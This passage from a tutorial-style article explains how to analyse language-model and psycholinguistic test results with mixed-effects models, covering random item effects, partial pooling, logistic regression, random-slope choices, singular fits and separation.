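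The simplest remedy is to average the repeated scores for each item and test the twelve averages, which in the example gives t(11) = 2.34 again. When a language model's answers vary randomly between runs, repetition still makes each item's average less noisy, but it does not add items. Even a large test set can be a single sample. Benito-Santos and colleagues warn that researchers who evaluate a new method on one fixed test set may wrongly extend a significant result to all possible texts.

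### What if nobody drew the sentences at random?

Since the 1970s, the usual objection to Clark's argument has been that researchers write their sentences by hand, reject the awkward ones and keep the ones that suit the experiment. Critics say that if the sentences are not a random sample, no formula can generalize a result from twelve of them to English as a whole.

Westfall and colleagues argue that a factor is random if other stimuli could have served the purpose equally well, so choosing sentences carefully does not make them a fixed factor. This definition determines which analysis matches the researcher's claim, but the chosen sentences may still not be typical of the ones the claim is about.

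In Newman and colleagues' results, GPT-2 made no mistakes on simple agreement with the hand-picked verbs. A mixed-effects model fitted to those scores would therefore have found no variation in accuracy between verbs, and would not have shown that other verbs were harder.

Selecting test items can also produce effects that do not exist. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes how psycholinguists choose a subset of words from a larger pool, and counts this among the researcher's choices that can lead to false positives. A researcher who tries several subsets and reports the one that showed the effect has a biased sample, however they analyze it later.

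The objection is right about the limits of random effects, but it doesn't justify going back to the standard analysis, which treats the items as fixed. That analysis assumes that new sentences would add no variation at all, a stronger assumption than that they would vary about as much as the ones in the study. A standard error that includes the variation between items estimates how much the result would change if the same researcher wrote another set in the same way. Uncertainty about other kinds of sentences is usually larger, so this standard error is better read as a minimum.

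Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, goes further than Clark, arguing that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample but not the stimuli, tasks or research sites that they also want to generalise over. He thinks this produces a high rate of false positives and sweeping verbal claims that have little connection to the statistics behind them. For language models, his argument would apply to the prompt wording and scoring method as well as the sentences.

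The commentaries published with Yarkoni's article disagreed on whether random effects solve the problem. Bear and Phillips argued that much of the variation that matters is systematic, not random, so adding random effects does not support general conclusions. The low accuracy of Marvin and Linzen's network on "herself" fits this description. It probably came from the rarity of the word or from gender bias, and a researcher would do better to test those causes than to average over them. Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç rejected Yarkoni's diagnosis altogether. They argued that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, so a study cannot sample from it, and that scientists should judge how far a theory generalises by testing its predictions in new cases.

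That last argument is weaker for narrow claims about grammar. Nobody can list every way to measure "memory", but a researcher can list the English verbs that have distinct singular and plural forms and sample from them at random, as Newman and colleagues came close to doing. Where such a list exists, the argument mostly doesn't apply. For constructions with no such list, a researcher can test directly whether a result holds on new sentences by using a second set from a different writer.

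### Choosing fewer sentences and looking at each one

Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis reject the goal that Coleman and Clark set. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), they argue that psychologists choose stimuli unsystematically, which makes hidden confounds likely, and report only averages, which makes the confounds hard to find. A confound is a difference between the conditions other than the one the researcher means to test. The paper proposes a procedure called Mix-and-Match for choosing stimuli systematically from different categories, and a graph called a stimulus plot for showing the result for each stimulus.

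Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, contrasts two goals for choosing stimuli. Researchers since Coleman have aimed for external validity, meaning that the effect should be about the same size for stimuli they did not choose. Simonsohn and his colleagues aim instead for internal validity, meaning that the chosen stimuli should produce the effect for the reason in the hypothesis. Advice based on external validity calls for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli. For internal validity, he says, five to ten carefully chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. The consistency of the results then matters more than the average.

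A stimulus plot has two panels. One shows the average for each stimulus in each condition. The other shows the difference between conditions for each stimulus, sorted by size, with a line for the spread to expect if every stimulus had the same true effect. The line slopes upwards because chance alone would make the observed differences vary. If five people each flip a fair coin 20 times, one of them will usually get more heads than the others.

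A 2022 study, for example, examined when people find it acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. It used 20 pairs of short stories, or vignettes, in which a person did something either intentionally or unintentionally. The average ratings for the two versions were 2.55 and 3.20 (p < .001). Simonsohn and his colleagues plotted the pairs separately and found that only 11 of the 20 were individually significant. Nearly half of the pairs showed little or no effect.

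The largest difference came from a story about a man who cut himself, either to deal with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal his secret to help him rather than to punish an intentional act. One story showed the opposite of the predicted effect. In it, a wife either kept opera tickets secret from her husband as a surprise or forgot to tell him about them, and keeping a surprise is hardly wrongdoing. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation and says the plots are meant to prompt it.

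A count of 11 significant pairs out of 20 could arise even if every pair had exactly the same effect. If the study had a 55% chance of detecting that effect in any one pair, we would expect 11 pairs to be significant, so the plot needs the line for chance variation.

Another of their examples shows more strongly why individual stimuli need to be examined. A 2023 study reported that body posture did not affect how willing participants were to choose a Black partner for a task, because they chose Black partners 23% of the time in one posture and 22% in the other. But about half the photographed partners individually showed a significant effect, some in each direction. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one. Posture therefore did make a difference, even though its average effect was correctly reported as close to zero.

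The plot is easier to interpret for a language model. Reading probabilities from a fixed model gives the same values every time, so all the spread between items is real and the line for chance variation is flat at the average. In the twelve-item example, nine differences are positive and three are negative, and the researcher can check whether the wrong version in those three items contains a common phrase or has fewer tokens. If the model generates its answers at random, some of the spread is noise and the sloping line is needed again. In either case, an explanation found this way needs a test on new items.

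Five to ten items may be enough to show that a preference for "are" over "is" comes from the grammar, if the researcher has ruled out other explanations for each item, but they are too few to show that the preference is general. A plot of five consistent results can look like strong evidence for a rule that fails one time in five. If a language model chooses the wrong verb form in 20% of the sentences of some kind, it still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five randomly chosen sentences all right, and an 11% chance of getting ten all right.

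### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

AI evaluators have started to make the same distinction. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. They compared the two with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

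Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and always gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty. But 70% as an estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%.

Now suppose that another language model, equally consistent, scores 76% on the same questions. The two disagree on 14 questions, and the higher-scoring one is right on ten of them, so it is certainly better on this benchmark. But if the two were equally good on questions of this kind, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would still occur about 18% of the time, so the evidence for a general difference is weak. *New Report* (2026), NIST's announcement of the publication, notes that some of the real language models also differed significantly in benchmark accuracy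 but not in generalized accuracy.

The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the question scores, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that more trials per question can make an estimate of generalized accuracy more precise. This is consistent with the example of the ten copies, because extra trials reduce the noise in each question's score but not the variation between questions.

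### Which claims need a random item factor

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to say, and the same data can support claims of both kinds:

| Claim | Treat items as a random sample? |
|---|---|
| The language model prefers the grammatical version by 1.5 bits on these twelve items | No. The figure is exact if the probabilities are fixed. |
| One language model scores higher than another on this benchmark | No. Only the randomness of generated answers matters. |
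| The language model sometimes breaks the rule | No. One clear failure is enough. |
| The language model follows the rule in sentences of this kind | Yes |
| One language model is better than another at this construction | Yes. The differences between the two may vary from item to item. |

Westfall and colleagues describe cases in which stimuli need not be treated as a random factor, even for a general claim. If a study includes every possible stimulus, such as all the single-digit numbers, there are no others to generalise to. A test of whether a language model handles "himself", "herself" and "themselves" can also include every pronoun the claim covers. But the sentences around the pronouns are still a sample, so the analysis should treat them as a random factor.

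Continuous quantities, such as the dose of a drug or the number of words between a subject and its verb, are also not random factors. A researcher can enter this distance in the regression as an ordinary predictor, but the sentences written for each distance are still a sample.

The standard analysis is correct when every participant sees different stimuli, because no stimulus then affects more than one person's results. Similarly, a researcher testing a language model can use a new sentence for every observation. A t-test on 120 observations would be legitimate if the 120 sentences were written separately, but not if they were generated from a list of four verbs, because the verbs would then be repeated as the twelve items were.

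## How does a mixed-effects model separate an effect from item variability?

Averaging the scores for each item is enough when a language model scores the same sentences ten times, but it hides how much readers differ when people read the sentences. A mixed-effects model avoids this by splitting each score into parts shared by every score, parts specific to one participant or one item, and noise.

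### Building the equation

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, build the regression by adding one source of variation at a time. The same steps are easy to follow with numbers that Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, invented. Three participants respond to three words, each after a short and after a long delay, and the score is the response time in milliseconds. Because the data are invented, every part of every score is known. Participant 1 took 475 ms to respond to word 1 after the short delay, and that figure breaks down like this:

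| Term added | Value (ms) | Prediction so far (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, β₀ | 522.2 | 522.2 |
| Effect of the short delay, β₁ | −19.0 | 503.2 |
| Participant 1's intercept, S₀ | −26.2 | 477.0 |
| Participant 1's slope, S₁ | +11.0 | 488.0 |
| Word 1's intercept, I₀ | −28.3 | 459.7 |
| Noise, e | +15.4 | 475.1 |

The first two rows are an ordinary regression:

score = β₀ + β₁·X + e

X is 0 for the long delay and 1 for the short one, so β₀ is the average response time after a long delay and β₁ is the average change when the delay is short. Both are fixed effects. This regression predicts 503.2 ms for every response after a short delay, regardless of the participant or the word. It treats all 18 responses as independent evidence, which is the same mistake as treating ten copies of twelve sentences as independent evidence.

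Participant 1 responds 26.2 ms faster than average in both conditions. This deviation in overall level is a random intercept. Participant 1 also gains less than others from the short delay, 8 ms instead of 19, and this 11 ms deviation in the size of the effect is a random slope. Word 1 has a random intercept too, because everyone responds to it 28.3 ms faster than to the average word. Adding the word's intercept makes the prediction for this particular response less accurate, but the 28.3 ms applies to all six responses to that word.

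Baayen and colleagues did not give the words random slopes. In the example that Barr and colleagues use, items cannot have them, because the two conditions are two types of word and no word belongs to both types. In a minimal pair every item appears in both conditions, so the regression can include random slopes for items. For such designs, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, write the full equation for participant s, item i and condition X:

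score = β₀ + S₀ₛ + I₀ᵢ + (β₁ + S₁ₛ + I₁ᵢ)·X + e

Coding the conditions as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1 makes β₀ the average over both conditions rather than the level of the condition coded 0. The effect β₁ stays the same.

If a researcher leaves out the random intercepts, differences in overall difficulty between items go into the noise and real effects become harder to detect. Leaving out the random slopes makes the average effect look more certain than it is, which raises the risk of a Type I error. It is harder to say how many of these terms a dozen items can support, since such a small set gives little information about any of them.

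### What the equation assumes

The regression estimates the distributions that these deviations come from, under the following assumptions:

- Each participant's S₀ and S₁ come from a normal distribution with mean 0. The spreads are τ₀ for the intercepts and τ₁ for the slopes, and the two may be correlated, for example if slow readers also show larger effects.
- Each item's I₀ and I₁ come from another such distribution, with spreads ω₀ and ω₁ and a correlation of their own.
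- The noise e is normal with mean 0 and spread σ, and every score's noise is independent of the others.

That makes nine numbers to estimate, regardless of the number of items: two fixed effects, four spreads, two correlations and σ. The squared spreads are the variance components.

Hand-built sets can easily break these assumptions. If four of twelve sentences share a verb, their deviations are not independent, and the researcher should add a random effect for the verb. The normal distribution also fits poorly when the language model handles most items well and fails completely on a few, as one of Marvin and Linzen's networks did with "herself". The average and the spread then describe neither group. A plot of the individual items will show this problem sooner than the regression output.

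### The same equation in lme4

A widely used program for fitting these regressions is lme4, a package for the statistics language R that Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014) describe in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*. The full equation takes one line:

`score ~ condition + (condition | participant) + (condition | item)`

The tilde means "depends on". Terms outside the brackets are fixed effects. Inside each bracket, the left side gives what varies and the right side gives the unit it varies between. The intercepts need no mention, because lme4 adds them automatically. A researcher can simplify the random part in several ways:

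- `(1 | item)` gives each item a random intercept but no slope, since 1 stands for the intercept.
- `(condition || item)` gives each item both, but fixes their correlation at zero. Bates and colleagues warn that the results then depend on where the predictor has its zero point, so the coding of the conditions matters.
- `(1 | subject/question)` is for nested units, such as exam questions that each belong to one school subject.

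Participants and items are usually crossed instead of nested, since every participant sees every item. That is why they have separate brackets.

With a fixed language model and no human participants, the formula has no participant term, and it must also leave out the item slope. Each item has only one score per condition, so the data cannot distinguish an item with a large true effect from one with a noisy score. The researcher therefore writes `score ~ condition + (1 | item)`, and the variation in slopes becomes part of the residual, which the model treats as noise. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models across languages, omits one of its interaction terms for the same reason.

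This gives the right answer when there is one score per version. For the twelve sentences, the regression returns the same average effect, standard error and t as the t-test on the differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the same equivalence for two language models that answer the same questions. The regression's residual standard deviation is 1.57, while the standard deviation of the differences is 2.22, because each difference contains the residuals of two scores (1.57 × √2 = 2.22).

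The same formula, `(1 | item)`, gives badly wrong results with repeated scores. On the ten identical copies, it gives a t of about 10.6, even further off than the 7.69 from the t-test on 120 differences. The random intercept accounts for each item's overall level, but the model still counts the ten copies of its effect as separate evidence. Adding the item slope corrects this if the answers vary between runs. Identical copies leave no noise to estimate, so the researcher should average them.

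Adding a random intercept for each question can make a comparison between language models more precise. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. With a random intercept for the subject only, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 0.0157. Adding an intercept for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test. All six language models answered the same questions, so a question's difficulty affects them all and should not count as noise in a comparison between them.

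### Telling item variability from noise

The software has to estimate how much of the spread between items comes from differences in their true effects. Suppose a researcher measures the effect for each item four times, using four different readers or four runs with randomly sampled answers, and single measurements of the same item have a standard deviation of σ = 2 bits. Even if every item had the same true effect, the item averages would differ by chance, with a variance of σ²/n = 4/4 = 1. If the item averages have a variance of 2, the extra 1 is the estimated variance of the true effects, so their estimated standard deviation is ω = 1 bit.

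For a balanced data set, where every item has the same number of scores, lme4 in effect gives the result of this subtraction. In general, it searches for the spreads that make the observed data most probable, which also works when some scores are missing.

The next question is what to conclude about one particular item. Suppose the set averages 1.5 bits and one item averages 5.5. The researcher could take the 5.5 at face value, although four noisy measurements are not much evidence. Or the researcher could ignore the item's own data and assign it the overall 1.5 bits. A mixed-effects model gives a compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling:

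estimate for the item = overall average + k × (item's average − overall average)

k = ω² / (ω² + σ²/n)

Here k, the shrinkage factor, is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the estimate is 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 bits. Half of the variance between the item averages is noise, so on average half of an item's distance from the mean is due to chance. With a single measurement, k falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 2.3 bits, while with sixteen, k rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 4.7 bits. For a fixed language model scored by its probabilities, σ is 0 and k is 1, so each item's estimate equals its measured value.

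The same quantities determine how much each item counts towards the average effect. An item with n measurements has a weight proportional to 1/(ω² + σ²/n). With ω = 1 and σ = 2, an item with sixteen measurements has a weight of 0.8 and an item with one has 0.2, a ratio of four to one. Pooling all the scores would make the ratio sixteen to one. The weights become more equal as the true effects differ more between items, because repeated measurements of one sentence then give little information about other sentences.

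Partial pooling is most useful when some combinations have little data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies it to 29,923 results from AI agents, covering 54 language models, 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a language model act as an agent) and 9 benchmarks. Some of these combinations have few results. *DEPART* covers 7 language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, which leaves hundreds of pairings to estimate. Separate estimates for each pairing would be unstable, so its regression treats the pairings as random effects and shrinks the estimates for those with little data towards zero.

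A drawback of shrinkage is that it also pulls the estimates for real exceptions toward the average. If a language model fails on one pronoun and the researcher has only a few measurements of it, that pronoun will look more typical than it is. A researcher who suspects that an item is an exception needs more data on that item.

### Reading the output

lme4 prints fixed effects and random effects in separate tables, and a researcher needs both. The standard example in Bates and colleagues' paper is a study of 18 people who slept three hours a night, with each person's reaction times averaged for each of ten days. The fixed effects are a baseline of 251.4 ms and an increase of 10.47 ms per day. The random effects have standard deviations of 24.74 ms for the baseline and 5.92 ms per day for the increase.

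The fixed effect of 10.47 ms per day is the estimated average slope across people. If slopes are normally distributed, about 95% of people have one between −1 and 22 ms per day, so a person's slope can be much smaller or larger than the average, and about 4% of people would not slow down at all.

For the twelve sentences, the average effect is 1.5 bits and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2.22 bits. Zero is 1.5/2.22 = 0.68 standard deviations below the average, and about 25% of a normal distribution lies below that point. So about a quarter of new sentences of this kind should show the reverse effect, with the language model preferring the ungrammatical version, as 3 of the 12 did.

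The confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.9 bits describes the average effect across all such sentences. The effects in single new sentences would mostly fall between about −2.9 and 5.9 bits. More items would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the variation between sentences. A paper that reports only "a significant effect of 1.5 bits (p = .04)" therefore leaves out that the rule fails in one sentence out of four.

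The estimate that a quarter of new sentences would show the reverse effect is rough. The share would be 48% if the true average were at the low end of its confidence interval and 10% if it were at the high end. The standard deviation is also uncertain, and the data are consistent with values from about 1.6 to 3.8 bits.

Variance components can also distinguish two test sets with the same average score. NIST describes two tasks on which language models averaged about 83%: solving word problems about simple tables of data, and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Scores on the table problems differed more between questions than scores on the logic problems did, but they varied less between runs on the same question. The errors on the table problems come mainly from particular questions, and a researcher can look for what those questions have in common.

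The estimates for single items can also be informative. NIST plotted the estimated difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for 22 language models. The chemistry questions stood out as difficult, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates.

An estimated correlation of exactly 1 or −1, or an estimated standard deviation of exactly 0, is a warning sign in the random-effects table. It usually means that there are too few data to estimate the term, not that the correlation is perfect or that the items are identical. In Baayen and colleagues' invented data with three participants, the true correlation between the participants' intercepts and slopes was −0.71, but the software estimated −1.00. It also estimated the standard deviation of the slopes as 11.7 ms instead of 9.65 ms.

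lme4 does not print p-values for these regressions because, with several random effects and an unequal number of scores, the ratio of an effect to its standard error (t) does not follow an exact t distribution. Baayen and colleagues explain that the available corrections are all approximations. Their rule of thumb for large data sets is that a t above 2 or below -2 is significant. But if 500 people read twelve items that differ in their effects, the threshold is closer to 2.2, as in a t-test with 11 degrees of freedom, despite the thousands of scores. The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods, which Mandujano Reyes recommends, estimate the degrees of freedom from the data.

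### Right-or-wrong scores

Many studies record only whether an answer is correct. A straight-line regression on such scores can predict an accuracy above 100% or below 0%, so researchers usually switch to a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an error, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

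log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 3 |
| 98% | 55 | 4 |

Log-odds can take any value, so the equation can add effects without predicting an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. Near 100%, the same step in log-odds changes accuracy by fewer percentage points. An effect of 1 always multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises accuracy from 50% to 73% but from 95% to only 98%.

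The right-hand side of the equation keeps its fixed effects, intercepts and slopes. The noise term disappears, because a probability of 88% already implies how often single answers will be wrong. In lme4 the function is called `glmer` instead of `lmer`, and the researcher adds `family = binomial`:

`glmer(correct ~ condition + (condition | participant) + (condition | item), family = binomial)`

*Mixed-effects logistic regression*, a chapter of an online textbook for linguists, analyses an example in which 27 people spoke 16 items and an assistant noted whether they had shifted the stress in the sentence. The baseline is −1.14 log-odds, so an average speaker shifts the stress in an average item 24% of the time. The main condition has an average effect of 3.77 log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1.27 between items. An effect of zero is about three standard deviations below the average, so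 the items differ in how strongly they show the effect, but almost none should reverse it.

For logistic regressions the software does print p-values, but they are approximate. In the same example, the printed p-value for pronouns making a shift more likely was .047, while the likelihood-ratio test, which is somewhat more accurate, gave .060. A result that is significant at .05 under one approximation but not under another is weak evidence either way.

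Published evaluations of language models now use the logistic version too. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests whether language models answer a question as well in its own language as in English. Its regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the size of the language model, the language of the question and their interaction, with random intercepts for each question and language. Each family of language models has its own intercept and its own slope for size. But the questions have no slopes, so the regression assumes that, for a given language model, translation into English changes the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for every question.

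Right-or-wrong scores carry less information than surprisals, so a small set can easily provide too little. Suppose a language model answers each of twelve questions once and gets nine right. It may have a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, or it may always get the same nine right and the other three wrong. One answer per question fits both possibilities equally well, so no regression can estimate the variability between items from these data. Estimating it requires several answers per question, either from the same language model or from several participants or models. Small sets can also cause a problem when the language model gets every item right in one condition, because the estimated log-odds for that condition are then infinite and the usual estimation methods fail.

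### A typical item is not the average accuracy

The fixed intercept of a logistic mixed-effects model, converted to a probability, gives the accuracy on a typical item, one whose random intercept is zero. If the fixed intercept is 2 and the items' random intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, that accuracy is 88%. The accuracy over all such items is about 78%, so reporting 88% as the language model's accuracy would overstate it.

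The gap arises because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not linear. An item with log-odds 2 higher than the typical item's has an accuracy of 98%, a gain of 10 percentage points. An item with log-odds 2 lower has an accuracy of 50%, a loss of 38 percentage points. Hard items therefore lower the average much more than easy items raise it. Stata Press' *Dichotomous or binary responses*, a textbook chapter, explains that the converted intercept is the median probability across units, while most readers expect the mean.

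Two language models can therefore have the same accuracy and very different intercepts. A model with an intercept of 2 and an item standard deviation of 2 gets about 78% of items right, and so does a model with an intercept of 1.24 whose items are all equally hard. A researcher who fits a separate regression for each and compares the intercepts would conclude that the first is clearly better.

Effects change in the same way. The textbook chapter analyses 294 patients being treated for a toenail infection, whose log-odds of infection varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4. In one treatment group, the odds of infection fell by 32% a month for any given patient but by only 16% a month for the group as a whole. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports the patient figure as the group figure roughly doubles the benefit.

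To estimate overall accuracy, the researcher has to convert to probabilities before averaging. One way is to draw several thousand random intercepts from the estimated distribution, add each to the fixed intercept, turn each sum into a probability and take the mean. The researcher does this for each condition, also drawing random slopes if the regression has them. The difference between the two means is the effect in percentage points over all items of that kind, which is the figure readers expect from an accuracy table.

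## Which random effects belong in the analysis when there are few items?

A dozen items are too few to estimate all nine numbers in the full equation well. Researchers generally agree that the regression needs random intercepts, but since 2013 they have argued about random slopes.

### The argument for every slope

For studies that test a hypothesis fixed in advance, Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal structure, which includes every random intercept and slope that the design allows. Few researchers did this at the time. Of 20 articles in a leading psycholinguistics journal that used mixed-effects models, three used the maximal structure, six included only random intercepts without giving a reason, and six did not describe their random effects at all.

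Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which 24 people respond to 12 or 24 items, and every item appears in both conditions. They generated 100,000 data sets for each set-up, with no true effect to measure Type I errors and with a real effect to measure power. These are the results at the .05 threshold:

| Analysis | Type I error, 12 items | Type I error, 24 items | Power, 12 items | Power, 24 items |
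|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Maximal structure | 5.9% | 5.6% | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| F1 (by participants) | 17.6% | 13.9% | 64.0% | 72.4% |
| min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% | 32.7% | 51.2% |

With random intercepts alone, nearly half the studies of a non-existent effect gave a significant result, which is worse than F1, a test that ignores the variation between items altogether. Extra items didn't help, because they shrink the reported standard error but not the error from differences between the 24 people, which this regression ignores. The high power in the first row mostly reflects the high false-positive rate. When Barr and colleagues tightened the significance threshold to bring that rate back to 5%, power with 12 items was 38% for random intercepts and 43% for the maximal structure.

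The same problem arises with repeated runs when a language model is tested without any participants. Suppose 12 items have true effects that average zero with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and single measurements of an item's effect vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 bits. A model with `(1 | item)` as the only random effect will falsely detect an average effect in about 13% of studies with 4 runs per item, 35% with 16 runs and 68% with 100 runs. A t-test on the 12 item averages has a false positive rate of 5% in every case.

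### The argument for fewer slopes

Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, object that the maximal structure soon becomes too complex for the data to support. If every item appears in k versions, the model has k(k + 1)/2 variances and correlations for items. That is 3 for two conditions, 10 for a 2 × 2 design and 36 for a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with the same number again for participants.

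Bates and colleagues reanalysed a 2 × 2 × 2 experiment with 56 participants and 32 items, to which Barr and colleagues had fitted the maximal structure with its 72 variances and correlations. The software found a solution after 39,004 steps, and the estimates looked reasonable. But a principal components analysis, which counts the independent directions in which the estimated random effects vary, showed variation in only four of the eight possible directions for participants and five of the eight for items. Their final model had random intercepts, one item slope and one correlation.

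The researchers' conclusions about the fixed effects did not change in this experiment or in three others from the same source. They therefore did not need the maximal structure, but using it did little harm to their main results.

Matuschek and colleagues measured how much power the maximal structure can lose. They simulated 50 participants who responded to 20 items in both conditions, with an average response time of 2,000 milliseconds (ms), a true effect of 25 ms and noise with a standard deviation of 300 ms. In the worst case for the maximal structure, the effect was the same for every participant and item, so the random slopes were unnecessary. Over 10,000 runs, the maximal structure had a Type I error rate of 3.0% and a power of 36.4%, compared with 5.1% and 45.5% for random intercepts alone.

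They therefore recommend starting with the maximal structure and removing one term at a time, as long as a likelihood-ratio test shows no significant loss of fit at a lenient threshold of .2. This gave more power than the maximal structure, at a similar Type I error rate, when the slopes had a standard deviation below about 40 ms. With 30 participants and 10 items, the gain was larger and extended to standard deviations of about 90 ms. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* later simulated designs where each condition has its own items, and found a less severe loss of power from unnecessary random effects.

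Much of the disagreement comes from how much the slopes are assumed to vary. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variance and the noise variance from the same range, so the two were equal on average. In the simulations by Matuschek and colleagues, the slope variance was never more than 16% of the noise variance. Bates and colleagues consider the earlier simulations unrealistic, partly because the simulated effects were larger than those in natural data.

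Human reading times are very noisy, so the second set of assumptions may well be closer to the truth for them. A language model scored by its probabilities has no such noise. If the model's answers are sampled at random, the researcher can usually add runs until the noise is small. The argument for dropping random slopes is therefore weak when a study tests only a language model.

Choosing by fit also fails if every candidate leaves out the slope for the effect under test. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) examines how group deliberation changes language models' judgements of moral dilemmas. Its appendix compares three random-effects structures. The second fits much better than the first (p < .001) because it lets the effect of repetition differ between dilemmas. But none of the three lets the effect of deliberation differ between dilemmas, so the better fit does not protect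 the main result.

### Slopes for interactions

Many questions about language models concern an interaction, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. For example, a researcher may ask whether the preference for the grammatical verb is weaker in one construction than in another. Each item belongs to only one construction but appears in both a grammatical and an ungrammatical version.

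Barr and colleagues first advised that an interaction needs no random slope of its own if one of its factors differs between items. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, called this advice technically correct but inadequate. The new rule is to include the slope for the largest combination of factors that vary within an item and take part in the interaction. In the example only grammaticality varies within an item, so the regression needs an item slope for grammaticality:

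`score ~ grammaticality * construction + (grammaticality | item)`

Barr simulated this design with 24 units (items, in the example). When the model omitted the slope, the Type I error rate for the interaction was 17% with 4 observations per unit and condition, 27% with 8 and 40% with 16. Including the slope kept the rate at about 6%.

Leaving one slope out of the random effects can be as bad as including only random intercepts. In a design with three factors, two of them varying within units, Barr left out only the slope for the interaction of those two. With 16 observations per condition, the error rate was 24%, compared with 20% for random intercepts alone. Including that slope and no others gave an error rate of 6%.

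### One score per sentence and condition

None of these rules apply when each item has only one score per condition, as is usual when a language model is scored by its probabilities. With two conditions, `(1 | item)` is then enough and matches a paired t-test, as the previous section showed.

With four versions per item, the two analyses can differ. The regression has a single residual, which averages the variation between items over three effects (the two factors and their interaction). If one effect varies a lot between items and the other two hardly vary, the standard error for that effect is too small by a factor of up to √3, and with 12 items the Type I error rate rises to about 26%.

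The remedy is to calculate the effect for each item and test those values. In Hu and colleagues' design with "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", suppose that "found" has these surprisals in the four versions of one item:

| | "kicked" | "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "who was" | 9.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| With "who was" | 5.0 bits | 4.5 bits |

Using "forgotten" lowers the surprisal by 3.0 bits when "who was" is absent and by 0.5 bits when it is present, so this item's interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits. With 12 items, a t-test with 11 degrees of freedom tests whether the mean of the 12 interactions differs from zero.

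### Singular fits

A fit is singular when the estimated random effects have no variation in at least one direction. In larger random-effects structures, this can happen without warning signs in the table, so Bates and colleagues wrote a function, `rePCA`, to detect it with a principal components analysis.

Singular fits are common with few items. In the previous section's example, the item averages had a variance of 2, and subtracting 1 for noise left the variance of the true effects. The observed variance falls below 1 by chance in about one sample in ten with 12 items, and in more than one in five with six items. Subtracting 1 would then give a negative variance, which the software can't report, so it reports zero. The researcher gets the standard error of a regression without item slopes, although the item effects do differ.

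In other cases the software finds no stable solution, which is called a failure to converge. Park, Cardwell and Yu (2020), in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, fitted the maximal structure to simulated data from 24 participants and 24 items. When the data had random intercepts but no slopes, the fit failed in 0.8% of cases with one two-level factor, 33.1% with two factors and 95.4% with three. When the data had all the slopes and correlations, it failed in at most 4.5% of cases. A failure therefore suggests that some of the slopes are small, but it doesn't show which ones.

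The order in which a researcher simplifies the structure matters more than the starting point. In the simulations by Barr and colleagues with 12 items, the Type I error rate was 5.9% after removing the correlations and 5.6% after removing the intercepts but keeping the slopes. The slope for the effect under test should be removed last. *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, a study of language acquisition, combined the two approaches by starting with the maximal structure, simplifying it until the fit was no longer singular, and then using a principal components analysis to check whether it was still too complex.

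A simulation that checks whether dropping the slope inflates error rates should use data in which the average effect is zero and the individual effects vary by a plausible amount. *The pleasure of effort*, a study of muscle responses during arithmetic, instead replaced the real measurements with random numbers 5,000 times and reran the simplified regression. It found error rates between 5.2% and 5.5% and concluded that removing the slope had not inflated them. But random numbers contain no differences in effect size between people, so the simplified regression is correct for them by construction.

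### Perfect scores

If a language model gets all 12 items right in one condition and six right in the other, the estimated log-odds for the first condition are infinite. Statisticians call this problem separation, because the first condition perfectly predicts a correct answer. The software keeps raising the estimate until the fitting procedure stops, and it often reports a very large effect with an even larger standard error, so a large difference between conditions can have a p-value near 1.

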